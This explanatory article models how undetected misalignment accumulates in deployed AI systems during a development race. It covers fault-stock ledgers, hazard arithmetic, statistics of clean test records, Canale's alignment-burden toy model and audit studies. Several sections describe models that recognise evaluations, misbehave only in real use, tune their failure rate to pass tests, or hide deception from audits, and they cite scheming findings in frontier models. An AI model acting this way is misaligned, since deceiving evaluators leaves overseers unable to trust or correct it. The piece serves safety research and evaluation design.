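# Modelling how hidden misalignment builds up in deployed AI systems during a race

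## Hidden misalignment and how a simulation keeps count of it

An AI system is misaligned when it behaves in ways that its developers or users did not intend. Latent misalignment is the portion that current tests and monitoring have not found in systems already in use. Because it cannot be measured directly, a few researchers simulate it. They make assumptions about how many faults arrive with each new generation of AI, how many of those faults testing catches, and how quickly developers repair the rest. They then track how much misalignment remains hidden as systems grow more capable and companies compete to build them sooner.

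Misalignment ranges from minor errors to loss of human control. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, gives the mild example of a chatbot that tells someone to walk to the car wash. The most severe form is a system with a lasting objective incompatible with human control, which no study has demonstrated in a deployed model. Harm is not part of the definition, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that OpenAI and the evaluation group METR both classify unauthorized or deceptive behaviour as misalignment even when it does no damage. The paper also warns against inferring misalignment from bad outcomes. If every failure counts as proof of misalignment, nobody can test whether a system is misaligned, so someone has to specify the intended behaviour in advance.

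A simulation needs a precise rule for what counts as misaligned, and EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* offers one. It replaces "misaligned" with "uncooperative", and counts a behaviour as uncooperative if a sufficiently mature later audit of the same frozen system would flag it. Researchers can then check for hidden misalignment, with a delay, by running next year's audit on this year's model. EleutherAI applies the rule task by task, because a model that misbehaves 5% of the time is neither cooperative nor uncooperative as a whole.

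*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) distinguishes observed alignment, which is how well a system does on the evaluation in use, from true alignment, which is how well it would do if every failure were known. At the start of the paper's toy model, developers have corrected 15 failures and missed 2 others, so observed alignment is 100% and true alignment is 15/17, or about 88%.

A deployed AI system may be available only to the organization that developed it, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They worry most about "scheming" systems, which covertly pursue misaligned goals, because a company could unknowingly use such a system in the research that produces its successors.

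In a race, each developer gains by being earlier than its rivals. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, analyses a version in which arriving sooner improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company wipes out what all of them stand to gain. Each company therefore keeps the advantage of its own speed but bears only part of the danger.

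### Chances, stocks and rates

Models of AI risk track different quantities, the simplest being the probability that one particular system is misaligned. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) includes a game that uses this probability. Chance determines independently whether an AI is highly capable and whether it is misaligned, and the humans must decide whether to let it continue. The probability of misalignment stays fixed throughout.

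Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also used probabilities, assigning rough values to six premises and estimating about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. A year later, he raised the estimate to more than 10%. One premise was that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that are "still superficially attractive to deploy", an earlier description of latent misalignment. The estimate is a single figure for five decades and doesn't show how the risk changes from year to year.

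The number of hidden faults across all systems in use is a stock that changes over time as releases add faults and repairs remove them. It can rise even while each release has slightly fewer faults than the last, if releases come fast enough and repairs slowly enough.

Hazard is a separate quantity, the rate at which catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that it has not yet occurred. A large stock of faults may create little hazard if the faults are trivial or the systems have no access to anything important, while a single fault in a very capable system could create a great deal.

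### The ledger

Beneath most models that follow hidden misalignment over time lies one line of bookkeeping:

hidden faults next period = hidden faults now − those found and fixed + new faults that pass the tests

Let M be the stock of hidden faults, N the number of new faults in each generation of systems, d the share of new faults that testing catches before release, and r the share of the existing stock that developers find and repair in each generation. The stock in the next generation is (1 − r)M + (1 − d)N. If N, d and r stay constant, the stock settles at (1 − d)N / r, where repairs equal the new faults that testing misses.

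In an invented example, each generation brings 10 new faults, tests catch 80% of them, and developers repair 30% of the stock of hidden faults. Tests therefore miss two faults per generation, and the stock settles at 2/0.3, or about 6.7.

Now suppose a race begins. The number of new faults grows by 20% a generation, tests catch only 60%, and repair falls to 20%. These figures are invented too.

| Generation | New faults | Pass the tests | Found and repaired | Hidden stock |
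|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 6.7 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 5.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 18.0 |
| 4 | 20.7 | 8.3 | 3.6 | 22.7 |
| 5 | 24.9 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 28.1 |

The stock roughly quadruples, and the two changes amplify each other. Growth in new faults alone, with the old testing and repair, would have brought it to about 12 after five generations. Weaker testing and repair alone would have brought it to about 16, on the way to a ceiling of 20. Together they bring it to 28, and there is no ceiling because the stock eventually grows by 20% a generation, the same rate as new faults.

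Capability growth affects N, because a system that can do more has more ways to go wrong. Racing affects d and r, because staff and computing power spent on checks can't be used to get ahead. Racing may also affect N. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that misalignment rose in nine cases out of ten after Qwen and Llama language models were trained for competitive success on sales, election and social media tasks. Those models were competing for audiences, though, so the result doesn't directly apply to companies competing over release dates.

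Average alignment, the share of behaviour or of AI labour that is aligned across all the systems in a model, matters once AI helps to build AI. Systems that write code or prepare training data for their successors can pass on their own faults. The ledger can include this by having each hidden fault seed i new ones in the next generation, which face the same tests as any others. If i is 0.75, the quiet version of the example settles at about 13 hidden faults instead of 6.7. In the race version, 100 hidden faults leave 80 unrepaired and add another 30 that pass the tests, so the stock grows by 10% a generation even if rising capability adds none. The tipping point, where i(1 − d) equals r, is at an i of 1.5 in the quiet version, which has better testing and repair, and 0.5 in the race version.

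Some faults develop after release, so release tests can't catch them. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that an AI whose motivations are largely benign at the outset can develop dangerous ones during use, and that this is the most likely near-term route to consistently adversarial systems. This is a judgement, not a measured rate. Adding one such fault per generation raises the count in the quiet example from 6.7 to 10, as much as adding five that do go through testing. Such faults also favour periodic assessment, which can cover the whole stock of faults and not just the newest arrivals. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than the current practice of assessing one model at its public release.

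The weakest assumption in the ledger is probably the single repair rate, which makes every hidden fault equally easy to find. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal give a good reason to doubt that. When developers correct the misaligned systems they can detect, the ones they cannot detect make up a growing share of those that remain. Suppose that no audit in use can find one of the two faults that slip through in each generation of the quiet example. The stock then gains one permanent fault a generation and never levels off, however diligently the developers repair the others.

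A plain count also gives the bad advice about the car wash the same weight as sabotage. Canale suggests weighting failures by severity or reporting them in tiers, which helps only if people can agree on the weights.

### Ten systems, one ancestor

Small risks add up quickly across many systems. If each of ten systems independently has a 5% chance of being misaligned, the probability that none is misaligned is 0.95^10, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance that at least one is misaligned.

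Independence is a strong assumption, because systems from one developer often share training data, reward signals and sometimes the underlying model. EleutherAI also notes that new training pipelines inherit a lot from old ones through convention and existing tools. In the extreme case, either all ten systems have a given fault or none do. The chance that at least one is misaligned then drops from 40% to 5%, but the chance that all ten are misaligned rises from about one in ten trillion to 5%. The expected number of misaligned systems is 0.5 in both cases.

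Real families of models presumably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a shared cause misaligns all ten systems with probability 2.5%, and separate causes bring each system's total up to 5%. The chance of at least one misaligned system is then about 25%, and the chance that all ten are misaligned is still about 2.5%. Shared ancestry makes it less likely that any system is misaligned, but more likely that many are misaligned together. It can also make repair easier, since a fault found in one system is a reason to look for it in the other nine. However, a test that misses the fault in one system will probably miss it in all of them, and a company that uses one system to check another from the same family gets less protection than it might expect.

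OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* documents a harmless trait spreading in this way. While training a "Nerdy" personality option for ChatGPT, the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. The habit grew gradually and became hard to miss only over several generations of models, with no sudden drop in a test score to reveal it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that the Nerdy personality produced 66.7% of them with only 2.5% of the responses. The other third appeared because a feedback loop in training had spread the habit to other modes. This single case from one company shows that a trait can spread unnoticed through a family of models, but leaves open how often a dangerous one would.

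### From hazard to probability

A hazard of 1% a month means that, in any month that begins without a catastrophe having happened, one occurs at a rate of 0.01 per month. To get from there to the probability of catastrophe over a longer period, add up the hazard over time. The total is the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

The exponential comes from multiplying chances of survival. If the period is divided into very short slices, the chance of getting through each slice is one minus the hazard times the slice's length, and the product of these chances approaches e^(−H) as the slices shrink. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. The probability is slightly below 12% because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has already happened.

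A monthly hazard rate is close to the monthly probability of catastrophe when it is small, but not when it is large. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the full-speed path begins with a monthly hazard of 0.0047 and finishes with one of 1.20. A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate, and if it stayed at 1.20 for a full month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be 70%. A cumulative hazard of about 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance.

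Hazards from independent sources add, so the 40% for ten systems can also be calculated by summing their hazards. A 5% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.051. Ten of these sum to 0.51, which the formula converts back to a probability of 40%.

Converting a stock of hidden faults into a hazard requires an assumption about how much each fault adds. Suppose, as a final invented figure, that each adds 0.1% a month. The quiet example's 6.7 faults then carry an 8% chance of catastrophe over a year, and the race example's 28 carry 29%. Both results depend on that 0.1%, which cannot be the same for every fault. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that unintended goals alone are not enough to support a prediction that AI will disempower humanity. On its account, systems would have to be misaligned in a much stronger sense, giving far too little weight to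 avoiding human disempowerment. Gan's model has no stock of faults, so it does not need a figure for each fault. Its hazard depends directly on how capable AI is, how fast it is advancing and how much safety research has accumulated.

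## What testing can show about one deployed model

The ledger treats the share of faults that testing catches as known, but in practice developers see only test results, and a clean record is consistent with many failure rates. For a single deployed model that misbehaves only in rare conditions, simple statistics show how strongly a clean record supports a low failure rate, provided that the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both.

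### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails each test with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If a model passes n tests without a failure, its failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests.

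After 10,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the model's failure rate is 0.03%. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. The true number could be zero, but the tests can't rule out that many. Even a billion clean tests couldn't rule out three failures in the next billion uses.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, adds that reviewers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects.

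The rule also assumes independent tests. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them safely will probably handle the others safely too. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) roughly corrects for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 tests are equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones. The limit on failures in a billion uses then rises from 300,000 to about a million.

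### Updating on 300 clean tests

Getting from a failure rate to the probability that a model is misaligned takes a starting estimate, or prior. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, and an aligned model never fails a test. If L is the chance that a misaligned model passes every test, Bayes' rule gives

P(misaligned, given a clean record) = 0.2L / (0.2L + 0.8)

| Chance that a misaligned model fails each test | Chance that it passes all 300 | Probability of misalignment after 300 clean tests |
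|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 15.6% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 19.5% |
| 0 (it recognises every test and behaves well) | 100% | 20% |

At a failure rate of 0.01%, the developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to lower the estimate to 1.2%. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests will lower it.

Developers don't know which row of the table applies to their model. Suppose a misaligned model is equally likely to fail 1% of tests, to fail 0.01% of them, or to recognise them all. Then 300 clean tests lower the estimated probability of misalignment from 20% to 14.4%, and 30,000 lower it to 8.0%. More clean tests can't lower it below 7.7%, because a model that recognises every test would pass them all.

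Models that developers would consider acceptable also fail sometimes, which makes them harder to tell apart from risky ones. Kaur compares a risky model with one that fails half as often. Shifting the odds tenfold toward the safer model takes 458 clean tests if the risky model fails 1% of the time, and 46,049 if it fails 0.01% of the time. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is therefore large enough for failure rates of 1% or more. But a model that fails one time in a thousand has a 59% chance of passing all 520. If the risky model fails less than about 1.4 times in 100,000, even 100,000 independent clean tests couldn't double the odds.

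### Why a misaligned model passes

A misaligned model may pass a test because its trigger is rare. Sometimes the trigger is just chance, since language models choose their words partly at random. More testing finds this kind of failure but requires many more samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

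A model could pass every prompt in a benchmark and still fail on most of what users ask, and more tests of the same kind won't reveal this if they leave out the same conditions. Kaur found that prompts from two popular safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, though, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. OpenAI cautions in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

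A strategic system behaves differently when it is likely to be under test, and it doesn't need consciousness or even much intelligence to do so. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily cut emissions. It also describes an experiment with digital organisms. To stop them from evolving to replicate quickly, researchers checked their replication rates in particular episodes, but the organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly everywhere else.

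### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

Red teams usually test a model by searching for an input that makes it misbehave. Finding one proves that the failure is possible, but if they find none, its probability remains unclear. Tail-risk estimation is meant to measure that probability, even for failures too rare to have appeared in testing.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's probability of producing a bad output, then look at how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. Under their method, the logarithm of that probability shrinks towards zero by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries.

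In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, these chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this pattern holds, the worst of 10,000 queries has about a 1 in 460 chance, the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60, and the worst of a million about 1 in 15. A developer who ran each of the original 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no dangerous answers.

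Jones and colleagues used 900 queries about dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model its role, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no misaligned choice in the smaller sample had a probability above 50%, which is when forecasting matters most.

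These are good results for rare triggers, but the test and deployment queries came from the same distribution, so the results do not show whether the method can forecast failures in unfamiliar conditions. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions also may not match what it does on a real task.

Measuring such small probabilities normally takes a great many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered version, and correct for the change. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely in the altered version as in the original, it counts as one thousandth of a failure. The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

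The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the risk from the network's structure, without having to find a single bad input. Suppose a catastrophic action requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. If they are independent, the probability is 0.01^20, or 10^−40, far too small for sampling to measure. This estimate depends heavily on independence, since features that tend to occur together would make the probability much higher. The approach might also expose a deceptive model, because such a model would occasionally mistake a test for real use and so be more likely than a benign one to misbehave during testing. In the experiments the center describes, its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

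### A system that chooses when to misbehave

Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to show how strategic behaviour changes how much evidence a clean test record provides. In their example, a coding assistant has a 50% prior chance of being misaligned. The developer runs 1,000 tests and deploys the assistant only if it writes secure code in all of them. Customers then use it 10,000 times.

If a misaligned assistant wrote vulnerable code 1% of the time, in tests as well as in real use, passing all 1,000 tests would lower the estimated probability of misalignment from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. If it could always tell tests from real use and wrote vulnerable code only in real use, it would pass every test and the estimate would stay at 50%.

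The more interesting case is an assistant that can't tell the difference. It has to pick one probability, p, of writing vulnerable code and use it everywhere. Suppose it gains 1 for each piece of vulnerable code in real use and nothing from writing secure code or from staying undeployed. Its expected gain is

10,000 × p × (1 − p)^1,000

which is highest at p = 1/1,001. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it does, it writes vulnerable code about 10 times. A clean record lowers the developer's estimate from 50% to about 27%, nowhere near 1 in 20,000. Running more tests wouldn't catch this assistant more often, because it would lower p to compensate and its chance of passing would stay near 37%. It would, however, do less damage once deployed.

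Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, get a more encouraging result by assuming that a misaligned system dislikes behaving well. It gains R from misbehaving in real use, loses 1 from behaving well there, and gets 0 if the developer never deploys it. The system knows the rules of the game but has what they call imperfect recall, meaning that it can't tell whether it is in a test and remembers no earlier episodes. A developer could create this condition by running identical copies of a system, each with the same memories.

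If the developer requires good behaviour in all n tests, the system chooses its probability of behaving well, g, to maximise g^n × [R − (R + 1)g]. The best choice is

g = n/(n + 1) × R/(R + 1)

With R at 9, the model passes 10 tests about 13% of the time, but passes 100 tests only about once in 100,000 attempts. It can't make up for the extra tests by behaving well more than 90% of the time, because deployment would then be worse for it than not being deployed. The chance of catching it therefore approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

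If the benefit of good behaviour is large enough compared with the harm of bad behaviour, the developer may do better to tolerate a few test failures and deploy a misaligned system than to catch it. If the developer runs many tests and commits firmly to the pass mark, even a misaligned system will behave well with probability close to R/(R + 1).

Whether the system remembers earlier episodes makes a large difference. If it does, the developer can keep it unsure whether it is being tested by choosing the number of tests at random, but only by committing to the number drawn. At the last possible episode, the system knows that it is in real use and will misbehave. A developer who is free to reconsider won't want to deploy it at that point unless the risk was acceptable before any testing. Chen and colleagues prove that, without commitment, testing a system with memory leaves the developer no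 better off than relying on the prior estimate alone.

The result for imperfect recall still holds when the model has some clues about whether an episode is a test, as long as every clue that could appear in real use also appears often enough in testing. Kovařík and colleagues show that if some clues appear only in real use, testing can become completely uninformative, however many tests the developer adds.

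Both analyses initially assume that the developer recognises every bad action. Kovařík and colleagues relax this assumption by adding an action that looks like compliance but serves a misaligned system's goals. The system then has no reason to comply sincerely, and tests catch only the misbehaviour that the developer can recognise. They also warn against reading too much into models this simple.

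### Whether current models recognise tests

Developers can already run copies of a model without memories of earlier tests, so imperfect recall is fairly realistic. Making tests indistinguishable from real use is much harder. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a random transcript from real use. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

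Models may be worse at telling tests from deployment when nobody asks them to, so Li and colleagues treat the models' scores when asked as an upper bound on what they notice unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, without the models being asked, internal activations separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it covers, with an AUROC above 0.7.

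A model can notice that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models sometimes said they were being tested, but this had little effect on how they behaved. However, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The effect probably varies by model and task, so no single correction would suit every test result.

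Even partial recognition of tests could greatly weaken the evidence from clean results. Suppose a misaligned model recognises 90% of tests, behaves well on those, and fails 1% of the rest. It then fails 0.1% of all tests, so 300 clean tests lower the 20% prior only to 15.6%.

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the evaluation company Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model mentioned being under evaluation so often that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. In an earlier study, OpenAI and Apollo trained models not to take covert actions, and the rate of such actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, the models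 also often became more aware of evaluations, which can suppress visible scheming without changing a model's aims. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

How often models mention tests isn't a reliable measure of how often they recognise them either. Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned tests in 16% of Apollo's samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model did not always say when it was aware of being tested.

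### Raising the chance of detection

Developers can also monitor a model in use, which covers conditions that tests before release leave out and provides an enormous number of observations. If a model fails 0.03% of the time and a monitor catches only 1% of the failures, a billion uses would still yield 3,000 detections. A strategic system also gains less from recognising tests if its real use is monitored too. But monitoring often finds failures after they have happened, which is too late if a single one is catastrophic. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest probability of a bad output as new queries arrive, which could give a warning before the first failure.

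Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, can reveal things that its behaviour doesn't. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users. Outside evaluators of commercial models often lack the access to internals that such methods require. Kovařík and colleagues add that an advanced system might also learn to mislead interpretability tools, although they think this could be harder than deceiving an ordinary benchmark.

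Developers can also measure detection by planting a fault in a model and checking whether their tests find it. Kaur recommends this positive control, and also measuring how often the same tests raise false alarms about acceptable models. Suppose an audit catches the planted fault 90% of the time and raises false alarms about 10% of acceptable models. One clean audit then lowers the probability of a fault from a prior of 20% to 2.7%. If the detection rate stays the same but the false alarm rate is 85%, a clean audit lowers it only to 14.3%.

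Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models suitable for this purpose but almost never publish how often their tests catch them. A published rate could still be too optimistic, because a planted fault may be easier to find than a real one, especially in a model that recognises audits. If the audit with the 10% false-alarm rate catches a real fault only 30% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability of a fault from the prior of 20% to 16.3%.

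## Canale's model: hidden failures that grow with capability

Developers can learn little from even a well-tested model about whether its larger successor will be harder to keep safe. To address this, Canale's October 2026 paper examines how much effort developers need to bring a model up to a fixed safety standard for each kind of risk, such as jailbreaks or deception, and how fast that effort grows with capability. The paper then uses a toy model to show how a system can keep a perfect score on its tests while hidden failures come to outnumber the ones developers find and fix.

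### The cost of holding a safety target

Canale calls this effort the alignment burden and assumes that it follows a power law:

B_r(N) = a_r N^(α_r)

Here r is the risk, N is a measure of capability such as the number of parameters, a_r sets the level of the burden, and the exponent α_r sets how fast the burden grows with N. When N doubles, the burden grows by a factor of 1.6 if α_r is 0.7, 2 if it is 1, and 2.8 if it is 1.5.

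If the safety budget grows in proportion to N, the threshold is an exponent of 1. Below 1, the burden takes up a shrinking share of the budget, so scaling helps. At 1, the share stays constant. Above 1, the burden eventually outgrows any fixed share of the budget, which Canale calls alignment debt. The threshold depends on how fast the budget grows, and would be 0.5 if the budget grew only with the square root of N.

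Developers could measure the burden by counting the distinct failures that a fixed red team finds, adding up the training needed to reach the target, or recording how much capability the model loses during that training. Each exponent reflects both a risk and a training method, so better methods could lower it.

### Four risks in a toy model

The toy model starts at a size of 384 units and produces 100 failures. Canale divides these among four risks and gives each risk a "shift", which is added to a base exponent of 0.7, 1 or 1.5. The table uses a base exponent of 1. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in the training signal.

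| Risk | Share at the start | Shift | Exponent | Failures at size 384 | Failures at size one million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 40% | −0.40 | 0.60 | 40 | 4,500 |
| Sycophancy | 30% | 0 | 1.00 | 30 | 78,000 |
| Reward hacking | 20% | +0.15 | 1.15 | 20 | 169,000 |
| Deception | 10% | +0.30 | 1.30 | 10 | 276,000 |

Ordinary testing detects every failure of the first three kinds but never detects deception. Developers correct every failure that is detected, so observed alignment, the share of detected failures they have corrected, is always 100%.

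True alignment is the share of all failures, including hidden ones, that developers correct. At the starting size, they correct 90 out of 100, so it is 90%. An audit that finds 80% of hidden failures would uncover 8 of the 10, giving 90 out of 98, or about 92%. At a size of one million, developers correct 252,000 failures and miss 276,000, so true alignment is 47.8%. The same audit would give 53.3%, and observed alignment would still be 100%. These percentages are shares of the failures that arise at each size, so they don't mean that the larger model misbehaves half the time.

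The percentages are the same for all three base exponents, because changing the exponent multiplies every kind of failure by the same factor. Hidden failures therefore come to dominate even in the version where visible ones get relatively easier to correct.

In the ledger's terms, tests catch all new faults of three kinds and none of the fourth, and nobody repairs the hidden stock. Canale's model includes no competition between developers, so a race would matter here only by bringing the larger sizes sooner.

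### Headroom

Each correction permanently uses up two units of the model's capability budget, which equals its size. Headroom is the share of that budget still free:

H = 1 − (total burden so far) / N

The model starts with 180 of its 384 units already used, which leaves 53.1% headroom. Correcting the first 90 visible failures uses another 180. If the model stayed the same size, headroom would drop to 6%, too little for developers to correct the next batch. If it doubles to 768 units, headroom returns to 53.1%. The ten deceptive failures use no units because nobody corrects them, so missing a failure leaves more headroom than finding and correcting it would.

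Canale's first proposition is that the fastest-growing corrected risk determines whether headroom lasts. If all three visible risks had an exponent of exactly 1, headroom would stay at 53.1% however many times the model doubled. With the exponents in the table, it first rises to 61.1%, because jailbreaks grow slowly. Then reward hacking begins to dominate the cost. It makes up 22% of visible failures at the start and 67% at a size of one million. By cycle 22, the developer can no longer pay for the corrections. An average exponent close to 1 would have hidden this, because the term with the largest exponent eventually dominates a sum of power laws.

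A developer might try to escape by growing faster. The second proposition describes what it takes to keep headroom above a floor. Once headroom has reached the floor, the model must grow in each cycle by at least

B(N) / (1 − floor)

where B(N) is the cost of correcting all the visible failures at that size. When the largest exponent is above 1, this cost grows faster than the model, so each cycle needs a larger percentage increase than the one before. The bigger model then brings still more failures to correct. With a base exponent of 1.5 and a floor of 25%, Canale's automatic growth rule doubles the model 2, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and 21 times in successive cycles. No real developer could keep this up. They would have to stop growing or relax the safety target, unless the assumptions about cost turned out to be wrong.

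Those assumptions are crude. In real training, one correction can fix a whole family of failures, later training can undo it, and developers mostly retrain larger models instead of carrying old corrections forward. Canale shows that the dividing line at 1 holds even if no corrections carry forward, because the effort needed to correct each new model would still grow faster than the model itself. The toy model's timing would no longer hold in that case.

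### Why small models give false comfort

The third proposition concerns forecasts. Suppose researchers measure the total number of visible failures at several small sizes and fit a single exponent. At any given size, the exponent of the total is an average of the individual exponents, weighted by each risk's share of failures. At the starting size it is

(40 × 0.60 + 30 × 1.00 + 20 × 1.15) / 90 ≈ 0.86

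As the model grows, the faster-growing risks count for more in the average exponent, which reaches 1.09 at a size of one million and then approaches 1.15. A fit on sizes from 384 to 3,184 gives an exponent of 0.91, so safety would appear to roughly keep pace. Extended to a size of one million, the same fit underestimates total failures by a factor of 4.6. Leaving out deception accounts for a factor of about 2.1, and the rising exponent accounts for the rest.

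This holds for any sum of power laws with different, fixed exponents. But if some failures level off or disappear in larger models, a fit on small models could overestimate the problem.

### What an audit adds

According to the fourth proposition, an audit without false positives never underestimates true alignment. The audit adds the hidden failures it finds to those already known. Since it can't find more than exist, the alignment score is either correct or too high. False positives could push the score below the true value, as could estimating a failure rate from unusually hard cases.

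If developers know the audit's detection probability, they can correct for it. At a size of one million, an audit that detects 80% of deceptive failures finds about 220,000, and dividing by 0.8 recovers the full 276,000. If they don't know the probability, the audit gives only an upper limit on true alignment. That limit can be far above the true figure if larger models are harder to audit. If detection fell from 80% at the starting size to 25% at a size of one million, the audit would show 79% alignment when the true figure was 47.8%.

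An 80% detection rate looks optimistic compared with the results in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs, even though it could make ten guesses. The best additional tool raised this to 58%, but its advantage largely disappeared on the models that were hardest to audit. With detection rates of 35.5% and 58%, the toy model's audit would report 72% and 61% alignment, respectively, at a size of one million. The comparison is loose, because naming one planted behaviour is a different task from finding a share of all failures. The investigator also ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

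### How much depends on deception's exponent

True alignment falls in the toy model because Canale gives the largest shift to the one risk that developers never detect. The paper acknowledges this and describes all the shifts as illustrative. Changing only deception's shift gives very different results:

| Deception's shift | True alignment at size one million | Where it ends up as size keeps growing |
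|---|---|---|
| +0.30 | 47.8% | 0% |
| +0.15 | 74.8% | 66.7% |
| 0 | 90.6% | 100% |
| −0.40 | 99.6% | 100% |

At a shift of +0.15, deception grows as fast as reward hacking. The other two risks eventually become negligible, leaving 20 corrected failures for every 10 hidden ones, so true alignment approaches its limit of two thirds. At a shift of 0, true alignment dips to 88% as jailbreaks lose importance, then recovers. The number of hidden failures still rises, and with a base exponent of 1 it reaches about 26,000 at a size of one million.

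So the argument depends on whether hidden failures grow faster than the fastest-growing visible ones. There is some reason to expect this, since developers correct what they can see, and the behaviour that survives correction may be good at avoiding detection. But the toy model assumes this, so it can't provide evidence for it.

### Measured exponents

Canale also estimated exponents for real language models, registering the analysis plans before looking at the results. Canale counted scaling as helping with a risk only if the whole confidence interval for that risk's exponent was below 0.9. The intervals below are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they account for several analyses.

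| Models | Risk | Exponent | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Attacks on a spam filter | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Scaling helps |
| Qwen2.5 | False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Qwen2.5 | Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Qwen2.5 | Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
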